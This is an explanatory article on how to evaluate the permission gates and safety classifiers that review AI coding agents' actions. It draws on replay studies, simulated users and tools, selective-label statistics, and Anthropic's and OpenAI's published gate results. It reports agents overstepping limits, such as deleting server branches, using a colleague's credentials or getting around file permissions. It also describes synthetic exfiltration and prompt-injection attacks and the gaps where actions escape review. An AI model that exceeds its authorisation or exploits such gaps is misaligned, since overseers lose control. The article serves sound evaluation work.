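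*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same device to agents, using two versions of each task that differ only in whether the prompt includes a consent statement. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that removing the statement of what the user had authorised raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey suggests that the agent was responding to the statement itself rather than inferring limits from the task. A gate could do the same, so the authorised twins in a test set should express permission in many ways.

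### Running the new gate and comparing

How a test presents the recorded action can determine the verdict. Sharma and colleagues built their tests from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. They couldn't run the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode separately, so they had to instruct the agent to propose each call. Auto mode allowed every call when they put that instruction in the user's message, but blocked many when they put it in the system prompt, the background instructions that an agent receives before the user's first message.

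The likely reason is that the classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of permission. If a replay tool recreates the branch deletion by sending a user message that tells the agent to run the delete command, the item becomes its authorised counterpart. Replaying through the agent also loses cases, because the agent doesn't always propose the call. In one comparison of two runs, only 3,150 of 3,551 calls reached the classifier both times. A team that controls its own gate can avoid both problems by sending the frozen input directly to it.

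The team should send each input more than once. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their tests on identical inputs, the five gates they studied gave the same verdict between 91% and 98% of the time. If the new gate disagrees with the old one on 5% of items, the team can't interpret that difference without knowing how often the old gate's verdict changes on the same input.

The results also need a separate value for reviews that failed. Jing and colleagues had a small language model review requests and answer in a structured format. In one run this gate stopped all 80 forbidden requests, but the model had denied only 22 of them. The gate stopped the other 58 only because the software couldn't read the model's answer. The same fault blocked most of the 80 permitted requests, so only 10 went through. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, the gate still stopped every forbidden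 request and let 71 permitted ones through.

The team should compare decisions item by item, because totals can hide what a new gate breaks. The repaired gate allowed 13 permitted requests that a version simply asking the same model for a decision had not, but it failed to allow two that the simpler version had. One was a refund within an employee's agreed limit, and the other was an update to a patient's care plan after a proper handover. Neither loss would be visible in the net gain of 11 requests. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing in advance a list of permitted requests that any new gate must continue to allow, so that gains elsewhere can't make up for losing one. The explicit version of the branch deletion would belong on that list.

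Researchers can also combine stored verdicts without running any model again. Jing and colleagues used them to calculate the effect of requiring two reviewers to approve each request. The second reviewer rejected the only one of 448 forbidden requests that their best reviewer had wrongly approved, but it also rejected 171 of the 757 permitted requests that the best reviewer had allowed.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI got their labels

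Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of their own gates, and the figures below are self-reported. "Exfiltration" means sending data somewhere it shouldn't go, and "prompt injection" means hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

| Test set | Where the label comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Not stated | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked |
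| Anthropic: 52 real overeager actions | Employees' denials and later flags | 17% let through |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Generated to be harmful | 5.7% let through |
| OpenAI: real requests to leave the sandbox, March 2026 | Users had approved them | 99.1% approved |
| OpenAI: synthetic overeager actions | Generated to be harmful | 90.3% denied |
| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | Generated to be harmful | 99.3% denied |

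Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 calls were benign. It may have assumed they all were, which would be nearly right. In that case, even correct blocks count as mistakes. A rate of 0.4% means about 40 blocks. If 20 of the calls were harmful and the classifier blocked 17 of them, only 23 of the blocks were mistakes, and the true false positive rate is about 0.2%.

The published figure could also make the classifier look better than it is. If Anthropic first removed the calls that employees had denied, it may have removed harmless calls that look dangerous, the kind a gate is most likely to block by mistake. Someone could settle most of the question by reading just the 40 blocked calls, because nearly all the others are harmless and a few wrong labels among them would barely change the denominator.

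The rate also depends on which calls are in the denominator. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include any of these. If half of the 10,000 were such calls, the rate for calls the classifier judged would be 0.8%. Trębacz and colleagues give both rates for Codex's reviewer, which denied 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox and 0.07% of all actions.

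OpenAI's 99.1% figure is based on the assumption that a request should run if a user approved it. If a user approved a dangerous command without reading it, the reviewer loses a point for denying it and gains one for approving it. The sample also leaves out requests that users rejected, so it can't show whether the reviewer would have rejected them too. The figure is best read as a measure of how rarely the reviewer would block requests that users approved under the old system.

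OpenAI measured recall on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) makes the same point about logs in general and recommends adding synthetic adversarial tests, though he is affiliated with the company behind a tool for running them. Synthetic cases can cover harms that haven't happened yet, but they are only as realistic as the person or model writing them can make them.

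Anthropic's results give some reason to worry about this, since its classifier missed 17% of the real cases but only 5.7% of the synthetic ones. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because the synthetic set covers only exfiltration, while the real one covers several kinds of overeager action. Still, sending a password to an unknown server is wrong in almost any context, whereas whether the branch deletion is wrong depends on what the user said. A synthetic set can easily end up with too many cases like the password one.

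For the same reason, OpenAI's 90.3% recall on overeager actions doesn't show that its gate is better than Anthropic's, which had 83% recall. OpenAI used invented cases, while Anthropic used real ones. Relying on Anthropic's cases also requires assuming that the actions someone caught resemble the ones nobody caught. OpenAI also reports 96.1% on a benchmark called MonitoringBench, but there the reviewer succeeds if it would reject any action in a sequence, which is easier than catching one particular action.

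### How much 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases is about 9 misses. The exact count is uncertain because the 6.6% that Anthropic reports for its first filter on the same set doesn't match any whole number of misses. Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how far the true rate could be from an observed one in a small sample. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

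( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For 9 misses in 52 cases, this gives

(0.173 + 0.037 ± 0.109) / 1.074, or about 9% to 30%.

The classifier could therefore be missing anywhere from one in eleven overeager actions to nearly one in three. For the 1,000 synthetic attempts, the same formula gives a narrower range, from 4.4% to 7.3%.

Even the wide interval assumes that the 52 cases are independent. If several came from one session, or from one employee with unusual habits, the real uncertainty is larger. Sharma and colleagues resampled whole tasks when they calculated their intervals, because a single bad rule can produce the same error in every test built from a task. Their scores hardly changed once they had used about a quarter of the tests for each task. More items from the same few sessions add little, so a team with a limited labelling budget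 should spend it on new sessions.

Now suppose that a new gate has a true miss rate of 10%, and the team wants to show that this is better than 17%. If it tests each gate on a separate set of cases, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.17 − 0.10)² ≈ 370 cases.

That is seven times as many as the 52 Anthropic had. Replay reduces the number needed because both gates judge the same items, and only the items on which they differ count towards the comparison. If the new gate catches 9% of all items that the old one misses, and misses 2% that the old one catches, about 175 items are enough. With 52 items, reducing the miss rate from 17% to 10% means going from 9 misses to 5. Even if the new gate caught four items the old one missed and newly missed none, the result could be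 due to chance, because two equally good gates that differed on four items would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight.

### How a test set wears out

Anthropic used its 52 cases to tune the classifier as well as to test it. It adjusted the first filter to catch more of them and compared different versions of the classifier's input on the same set. Tuning on these cases may partly fit the classifier to their peculiarities, so the miss rate on new cases could be higher than 17%. Anthropic says it will continue to expand the set.

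A test set also goes out of date when the agent changes, because different agents make different mistakes. Lim and Neo took the openings of 100 real sessions and had a language model continue each one towards a situation that might lead a coding agent to overstep. Of the three agents they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra to get around file permissions, and Kimi K3 to make changes when the user had only asked a question. If a team collected its harmful cases from one of these agents and then switched to another, it would have few examples of the new agent's most typical mistake.

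A policy change can also change an item's correct label. After Anthropic added its category of actions that the classifier should refuse even at the user's request, an item in which the user explicitly told the agent to send code to an outside service could change from "allow" to "block". If the team stored only "allow" or "block", without separate labels for harm and authorization, it has to review the item again.

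Missing context is harder to repair. According to Anthropic, the classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and it checks whether the destination of a push is public or private. Records from before these changes may lack both. A team can sometimes find out later whether a repository was public on a given day, but it usually can't recover someone's uncommitted changes. If it replays such an item, the new gate has to decide without information it would have in real use, so a wrong decision may be weak evidence about the gate's quality.

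The standard remedy for tuning is a test set that the developers never see. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test Anthropic's classifier. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

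Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures include attacks that Anthropic had worked on, so the result on the held-out attacks is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new ones. Anthropic doesn't give the held-out miss rate separately. If it also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, because half of the attacks missed before would still be missed, along with 2% of those caught before. Anthropic warns that neither the 12% nor the 7% applies to real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

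A held-out set also becomes less reliable as a test, though more slowly, because developers who see only the scores can still keep the changes that raise them and drop the rest. A team can slow this down by running the set only before a release and reporting only the totals. Once developers need to study individual failures, the team can move those items to the tuning set and replace them with cases from recent sessions.

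## Replaying whole sessions with a different agent

A team can test a gate by replaying single decisions, but to test a new agent, it has to let the agent work through the session from the beginning. The new agent might never propose the branch deletion, or it might propose it and respond badly to the refusal. Replaying the whole session is difficult because almost everything recorded after the first request is a reaction to what the old agent did.

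The table compares the branch-deletion session with one in which the agent asks before it acts. The details are invented.

| Recorded session | With an agent that asks first | Effect on the replay |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the agent to clean up old branches | The same request | None |
| Agent lists the branches on the server | Agent lists the branches on the user's machine | The recording has no result for this command |
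| Agent proposes deleting the server branches, and the gate refuses | Agent asks which branches the user means | The recorded refusal applies to nothing |
| Agent asks what it may delete, and the user names three local branches | Agent waits for an answer | The recorded answer happens to fit |
| Agent deletes the three, and the user tells it to ask first next time | Agent deletes the three | The recorded complaint is now unfair |

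If a replay tool sent the complaint anyway, the new agent might start asking about every step, and the test would measure behaviour the replay had caused.

The refusal is the easiest part of the replay to handle. When the gate is software, the team can run it on whatever the new agent proposes instead of repeating the gate's old decisions. The user and the tools, however, need substitutes.

### From a fixed script to a model of the user

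The simplest way to replace the user is to resend the recorded messages in order. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar method for tools, called "mock" replay, which gives a new model the recorded tool outputs and compares its conclusions with the original ones. Mock replay uses few resources and touches no live system, but it works only while the new agent makes the same calls as the old one. In the branch example, the two agents' calls differ from the first one.

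*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the content and order of the user's messages but adapts their timing. Each session has a conditional script that lists the user's later messages and the circumstances in which each one applies. After every turn by the new agent, a language model reads a summary of the turn and either sends a message or, by default, sends nothing. The complaint in the branch session would apply only if the agent had tried to delete something on the server without asking, so an agent that asked first would never receive it.

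The script has no message for situations that the recorded user never faced. If the new agent asks whether it may delete a branch that a colleague created, no recorded message answers the question. The simulated user also can't interrupt an agent during a turn, so this kind of replay can't reproduce a session in which the user stopped a deletion halfway.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replaces the list of messages with a model of what the user wanted. Language models use the recording to draft, review and revise a set of intents, each an outcome or a piece of information the user wanted. Every intent has criteria for accepting the agent's work, and some have conditions that determine when the user raises or drops them. For the branch session, the main intent might be that the old branches are gone. Its criteria would be that the three local branches no longer exist and that every branch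 on the server still does. The user would raise a second intent, that the agent should ask before touching the server, only if the agent had failed to ask.

After each turn by the new agent, the simulator takes three steps:

1. A language model judges the agent's actions and messages against the criteria and conditions.
2. Ordinary code updates the state of each intent, for example from blocked to open when its conditions are met, or to satisfied when the work meets all its criteria.
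3. A language model chooses which open or unsatisfied intents to bring up and writes a reply in the user's style.

In one real session, a developer asked for a small change to a command's help text. A review of the change suggested adding a hint for users, and the developer asked for that too. Kim and colleagues made the hint an intent that applies only if a review suggests it. The simulated user asked for the hint in a replay where the new agent's review suggested it, but not in a replay where the review didn't mention it.

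### A score that counts the user's messages

Two agents can finish the same work while demanding very different amounts of help. SWE-WhatIf therefore adjusts the percentage of goals that the agent met, *s*, for the number of messages it needed:

score = *s* × (*n*_real + 1) / (*n*_sim + 1)

Here *n*_real is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request, and *n*_sim is the number the simulated user sent. In the branch session above, *n*_real is 2. An agent that repeats the original course of events also needs two messages, and scores 100 × 3/3 = 100 if it meets all the goals. An agent that asks first needs only one, and scores 100 × 3/2 = 150.

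An agent that correctly guesses which branches the user means needs no messages and scores 100 × 3/1 = 300. If a wrong guess deletes the server branches and scores 0, an agent that guesses right half the time averages 150, the same as the agent that asks. The score is reasonable for comparing how much work agents leave to their users, but a team interested in safety should report harmful actions separately, so that lucky guesses can't offset them.

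### How faithful the simulated user is

Kim and colleagues tested their simulator on 89 sessions, 65 from SWE-Together and 24 from SWE-chat. They compared it with SWE-Together's scripts and two less specific designs. One design, from *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), simulates a terse senior developer who reveals requirements one at a time. The other received the same intents and criteria with a plain instruction to reply as the user.

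| Simulator | Similarity to real reply (0–100) | Similarity over three replies in a row | Win rate of the agent that avoids known mistakes | Replays with a request for extra work | Replays where the user wrongly stays passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% | 52.2% | 5.6% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% | 44.9% | 96.1% |
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6% | 70.2% | 3.4% |
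| Plain instruction | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1% | 64.0% | 1.7% |

A model judge rated similarity in content and style from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings. SWE-WhatIf's 53.2 equals about 3.1 out of 5, so even the best replies were only moderately like the real ones. Its lead over SWE-Together nearly disappeared (45.1 to 44.7) when the researchers paraphrased the sessions and merged some messages.

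Nobody knows what the user would have said to a different agent, so similarity to the real user's replies can't show whether a simulator adapts properly. The researchers tested this indirectly by replaying each session with one agent instructed to repeat the actions the user had objected to and another instructed to avoid them. If the simulated user behaves like the real one, the agent that avoids those actions should usually score higher. With SWE-WhatIf, that agent won 52 sessions, lost 23 and tied 14, a win rate of 66.3% when ties count as half, compared with 50% by chance. None of the other three designs produced a statistically significant difference.

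This is good evidence that the simulated user notices when an agent avoids an old mistake, but it isn't evidence about new mistakes. SWE-WhatIf's simulated user reacts to something only if the recording gives evidence of the user's view on it. Kim and colleagues give the harmless example of an agent that adds comments to the code, but the same rule would apply if a new agent opened a password file that the old one had never opened. A replay without objections therefore doesn't show that the agent did nothing alarming.

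Some of the simulated user's requests for extra work, such as showing changes or rerunning checks, waste the agent's time. Others could do more damage in a test of a gate, because they ask for commits that the real user never requested. If the gate treats the user's messages as permission, as Claude Code's classifier does, an invented request could authorise an action that the gate should block. Before scoring the gate's decision, a team should check that the recording supports any permission given in a simulated reply.

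SWE-Together's scripts had the opposite weakness. When the new agent departed from the recorded session and no scripted message applied, the simulated user mostly accepted the work or told the agent to continue.

In these tests, language models built the intent models, wrote the goals, played both the user and the agent, and scored the results. One researcher labelled errors in 100 replays by hand, and a model's labels agreed reasonably well with the researcher's (Cohen's kappa of 0.65). The same model then labelled the rest, so the error rates in the table are estimates.

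Sixteen users of coding agents read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. When Wu and colleagues asked annotators to pick the real user from pairs of sessions, they chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. However, when Kim and colleagues ran SWE-Together's scripts on a different model, a model judge could tell the resulting sessions from real ones almost every time. It is probably easier to sound human to an annotator than to behave like one particular user.

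The simulated user can also change an agent's results. When Raghavendra and colleagues replaced their simulated demanding developer with a neutral user, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of 75 tasks instead of 22.7%, and the average number of exchanges fell from about seven to fewer than four. Teams should therefore use the same simulator for every agent they compare, and repeat the comparison with a second simulator.

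### Substitutes for the tools

A replayed agent with live tools could delete real branches. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using a language model to simulate the tool results instead. OpenAI used 120,000 recorded sessions between its employees and agents based on GPT-5.4 to preview agents based on GPT-5.5. The tool simulator had the original continuation, the repository as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and responses, and read-only access to some outside sources. With these resources, simulated runs passed as real in 49.5% of comparisons, up from 11.6%. A rate of 50% would mean that a discriminator couldn't tell simulated runs from real ones.

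The rest of the original session is probably less useful once the new agent takes a different path. A simulator given the server's list of branches can reproduce that list, but it has to infer the list of local branches from the rest of its input.

OpenAI reduces divergence by replaying only one response per conversation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) keep a recorded conversation up to one of the user's messages and have the new model write only the next response. In ChatGPT conversations, they could separate errors caused by an unrealistic environment from those caused by starting with an older model's conversations. Their worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, but with a perfectly realistic environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

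That is a reason to make the tools realistic before focusing much on the simulated user. However, the comparison excluded coding sessions, where an agent that receives one wrong tool result early on may act on it for the next hundred calls.

### What would have followed a stopped action

Even a perfect copy of the recorded session would not contain the result of a blocked action. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem when a safety driver takes over, because nobody sees whether the car would have crashed. One solution is to simulate what would have happened from the moment of the takeover.

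*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes simulations of what Waymo's cars would have done if no one had taken over from the driving software. The data cover more than 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all in 2019. The researchers gave the software the car's position, speed and sensor record from before the takeover and simulated the next few seconds. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else on the road.

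An overlap didn't prove that there would have been a collision. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. The car behind has no reason to brake, so its recorded path may run through the simulated, slower car. If the car ahead had stayed slow, the driver behind would probably have braked. In such cases the researchers replaced the recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

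In simulation, 27 of the takeovers led to contact and the rest, more than 99.9%, did not. The cars also had 20 actual contacts, two of which would have been worse without the takeover. The paper classes those two as simulated, which gives 47 events, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Five of the eight events serious enough to set off an airbag were simulated, so Waymo would have missed most of the serious cases if it had counted only what happened. Counting every takeover as a prevented collision would have exaggerated the number at least a thousandfold, since most takeovers had nothing to do with safety.

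Waymo produced these figures about its own cars, and they depend on assumptions about how other people would behave. In the one head-on case, the researchers assumed that a driver coming the wrong way was too impaired or tired to swerve. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened and some apparent near misses might have been collisions. A companion paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), describes using a test track to check parts of the simulation, such as the car's hard braking.

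The researchers used the software that was running at the time of each takeover, because Waymo had improved later versions using what it learned from those takeovers. To estimate what a refusal prevented, a team should likewise simulate the agent that the gate stopped. Running a newer agent from the same point tests instead whether the problem would still arise.

### Actions with outside effects

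Waymo had to simulate only a few seconds of traffic, whereas a deleted branch may cause no trouble until a colleague looks for it a week later. To simulate forward from the refused deletion, a team would need to get at least the following right:

- **The state of the server.** Which branches matched the pattern at that moment, and did any of them hold work that existed nowhere else?
- **Whether the command would have worked.** The server might have rejected it because the user lacked permission or because someone had protected the branches.
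- **What the agent would have seen next.** If the deletion succeeds, a later listing has to omit the deleted branches.
- **How others would have responded.** A colleague might have restored a branch from a local copy, or an automatic release might have failed without it.

The team can settle the first three by running the command on a disposable copy of the server, restored to its state on that day. The fourth requires a model of other people, as it did for Waymo. Nearly all the harm from an email to a customer depends on how someone responds, so a copy of the mail server would add little. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes tests of customer-service agents, does not address this problem. The tools in those tests return invented responses whenever a real call would change something, so the tests do not cover persistent state or side effects.

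Some questions have no recorded answer, such as whether the user would have minded losing a particular server branch. Simulating each plausible answer and reporting the range of results is better than picking one answer. Schwall and colleagues suggest improving their own method in a similar way, by assigning probabilities to several possible reactions.

### Which sessions qualify for replay

SWE-Together and SWE-WhatIf avoid most of these difficulties by excluding the sessions that cause them. Wu and colleagues rejected sessions whose main result depended on live services, deployments or private credentials, though they accepted a final upload of finished code. Only 109 of 11,260 sessions, about 1%, passed all their filters. Kim and colleagues required that a new agent be able to redo the work without outside resources. A clean-up of branches on a shared server would probably fail both tests.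 The results apply mainly to coding work inside a repository, and much less to the actions outside it that gates most need to check.

Kim and colleagues also included a session among their 89 only if the user had objected to at least one of the agent's actions, because their adaptation test requires an objection. This excludes every session in which the old agent satisfied its user throughout, so the replays can't show whether a new agent would do worse in those sessions.

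The rule probably raises scores too. The real user's message count includes the corrections that qualified the session. If the old agent ran the session again, it might avoid some mistakes by luck, need fewer messages and appear to have improved. All five ranked models scored higher than the percentage of goals they met. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, met 65.3% of goals and scored 81.6. Some of that bonus may reflect better agents, but some could come from the choice of sessions.

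Comparisons between agents on the same sessions are safer, but they may not hold in ordinary use. GPT-6 Sol ranked first of the five agents on tasks where none of the user's requests depended on a situation arising during the work, and fourth on tasks where at least one did. If sessions with objections contain more tasks with such conditional requests, a ranking based on those sessions will understate how well GPT-6 Sol does in everyday work. A team choosing an agent for everyday work should replay a random sample that includes sessions without objections, and report the results for sessions without objections separately.

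## What a record of interventions leaves out

Even a random sample of recorded sessions can give a false picture of what agents do, because some outcomes, actions and people never enter the record. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) notes that the data available for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve. The record from an agent's gate therefore has five gaps. Nobody sees what a refused action would have done. Allowed actions can do harm that nobody notices. Some actions never reach the gate, and some people's sessions are never recorded. The gate and the agent that produced the record may also no longer be in use.

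The table shows the first three gaps.

| At the gate | If the action is harmful | If the action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Not observed, because the harm never happened | Not observed, unless a person releases the action and it runs |
| Allowed | Observed only if someone notices the harm | Looks the same as harm that nobody noticed |
| Never reached the gate | No decision to record, though the harm may come to light elsewhere | No decision to record |

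### Refused actions have no outcome

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Judges don't release people at random, so a model that predicts well for released defendants may predict badly for those who stayed in jail.

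De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, state what a model learns from such data. It estimates

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1) instead of P(*Y* = 1 | *X*)

where *Y* = 1 is the bad outcome, *X* is what the model knows about the case, and *D* = 1 means that the decision allowed the outcome to happen or not. For an agent's gate, *D* = 1 means that the gate let the action run.

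Suppose agents propose 1,000 branch deletions on a server in a month. In 900 cases the user has named the branches and the gate allows the deletion, and 9 of these deletions destroy something the user wanted. In the other 100 the request is vague and the gate refuses the deletion, but 40 of these would have destroyed something the user wanted. The log shows 9 harmful deletions in 900, or 1%, while the true rate is 4.9% for all 1,000 proposals and 40% for the vague requests. A team that relied on the 1% might decide that its gate could safely allow all server deletions.

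More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Statisticians often repair an unrepresentative sample by weighting it, so that a case with a one in ten chance of entering the sample counts ten times. That works only if every kind of case has some chance of entering. If the gate refuses every vague deletion, none enters the sample, so there are none to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is common under selective labels, because the cases people find easiest to refuse never get an outcome.

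The resulting errors can also stay hidden during testing. De-Arteaga and colleagues used records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where the outcome was known only for calls that staff had chosen to investigate. In a partly artificial version of the data, they gave a negative outcome to every call that staff were not very likely to investigate. A model trained only on investigated calls did very badly in part of its range, but the failure showed only when the test set included calls that staff had confidently screened out. Those calls were low-risk, whereas the outcomes missing from a gate's log are for the actions the gate considered most dangerous, so undetected errors could do more harm.

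Overrides supply a few of the missing outcomes, since an action that a person releases may then run. But people tend to release actions they believe are safe, so harmless results among released actions are weak evidence about the actions that stayed blocked. The person may also know something that isn't in the log, such as that the colleague who owned a branch has left the company. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls it confounding when information missing from the data affects both the decision and the outcome, and warns that standard statistical corrections then can't fully remove the effect of selective labels.

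### Harm that nobody notices

An allowed action has an outcome, but someone has to find it. Verification bias arises when how a case looks affects whether anyone checks it. In medicine, for example, a test can seem better than it is if doctors follow up mainly on patients who test positive and never discover the illnesses it missed.

*A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers data in which some true cases have a label and all the rest have none. It gives the example of a sick person who may or may not see a doctor, depending on how bad the symptoms are and whether the person can afford it. The chance that a true case gets its label is the propensity score,

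*e*(*x*) = P(*s* = 1 | *x*, *y* = 1)

where *y* = 1 means that the case is real, *s* = 1 means that it has a label, and *x* is everything known about it. For agents, this is the chance that someone reports a harmful action, given what kind of action it was.

A deleted production table causes errors within minutes, whereas a password copied into a shared log file may go unnoticed for a year. Suppose a gate has let through 100 harmful actions, of which 20 are conspicuous, like the deletion, and 80 are quiet, like the leak. If people notice 90% of the conspicuous ones and 5% of the quiet ones, the team knows of 22 cases, 18 conspicuous and 4 quiet. A new gate that catches 95% of conspicuous harm and 40% of quiet harm will catch about 85% of the known cases but only 51% of all 100. Conspicuous harm often matters more, but people may fail to notice a leaked password precisely because the thief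 is careful.

*Shall We Approve?* describes two harmful actions that a log of requests and commands would not reveal, because each command was exactly what the user had requested. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, and the tool also replaced a source file with a comment. In the other, a command to update a database also dropped three of its tables. Claude Code's auto mode, with a substitute model as its classifier, allowed both. *Shall We Approve?* found the harm by comparing files and databases before and after the commands. The database, for example, had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. Without such a comparison, both actions would be recorded as harmless approvals until somebody noticed the damage.

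### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoids both gaps because the researchers knew in advance that every test command was dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

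Anthropic reports that testers blocked 143 commands and the classifier blocked 937, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, which leaves 137 that both blocked.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, or 11.0%, but only 6 of the 143 that testers had denied, or 4.2%. A test set made only of the testers' denials would therefore have understated its miss rate by a factor of about 2.6.

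This is because the testers and the classifier tended to catch the same commands. If their decisions had been unrelated, the classifier would have missed about 16 of the 143 instead of 6. Presumably some commands looked dangerous to almost any reviewer, and these made up a larger share of the commands the testers stopped than of those they let through.

The 4.2% is based on six commands, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 9%. Even if the 11.0% were exact, the understatement could be anywhere from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of five or six. The uncertainty is greater if many testers saw the same command, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used.

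Adding the classifier's own refusals to the test set would make the measured miss rate even less accurate. Of the 943 commands that the tester, the classifier or both stopped, the classifier missed only 6, or 0.6%, which is about one seventeenth of its true miss rate in the study. In ordinary use, the 110 commands that neither stopped would be logged as approvals and would look the same as safe commands unless somebody later noticed the damage.

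Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment, the Oracle Test, in which one considers what concerns would remain if a model could predict the available label perfectly. A gate that perfectly predicted which commands these testers would deny would have blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The other 910 are errors in the label, so better prediction of human denials can't improve on that result.

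The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise. The obvious explanation is fatigue or habit, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have worked differently from the start. Either way, if equal numbers of dangerous commands arrived early and late, more than three quarters of those the testers blocked would be early ones. A test set built from the blocked commands would contain few of the problems that arise late in a long session.

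The 2.6 figure may not hold for real work. The testers were judging clearly dangerous commands in an environment that wasn't their own, and they had nothing to lose by approving them. More importantly, they knew little that the classifier didn't. A real user who types "clean up old branches" knows which branches they meant and may catch mistakes that the classifier can't see. If so, human denials would include more of the classifier's hard cases, and a test set made from them could even overstate how often it misses. For the same reason, the set of 52 overeager actions that Anthropic collected from denials and later flags could overstate or understate the classifier's misses. The study's comparison also included no harmless commands, so it can't show how often the testers or the classifier would have blocked ordinary work.

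### Actions the gate never sees

A record of blocked actions leaves out any action the gate doesn't review. Codex's reviewer doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox, and Claude Code's classifier doesn't check file edits inside the project. Anthropic exempts those edits on the grounds that developers can review them through version control.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what can go wrong under this exemption. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four kinds of operations work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they could match and how risky the environment was. Fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorised in each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the requests in auto mode, inside isolated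 containers with imitations of the real tools.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if it affected a target outside the authorised set.

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reviewed the action | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edit that skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
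| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

From end to end, the gate missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81.0%. An analyst working only from the classifier's decisions would have found 64 misses in 91, or 70.3%. The two figures are connected by

end-to-end recall = share of harmful actions that the gate reviews × recall on those it reviews

which here, with unsafe actions in place of harmful ones, is 64.1% × 29.7% = 19.0%. Even a perfect classifier would have missed the 51 unsafe file edits, or 36% of the total. No amount of replaying its past decisions would reveal this, because those edits produced no classifier decision to replay.

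Ji and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to evade the classifier. The agent used whichever tool was available. The gate made little difference to the final result. The agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely without it and 32.8% with it.

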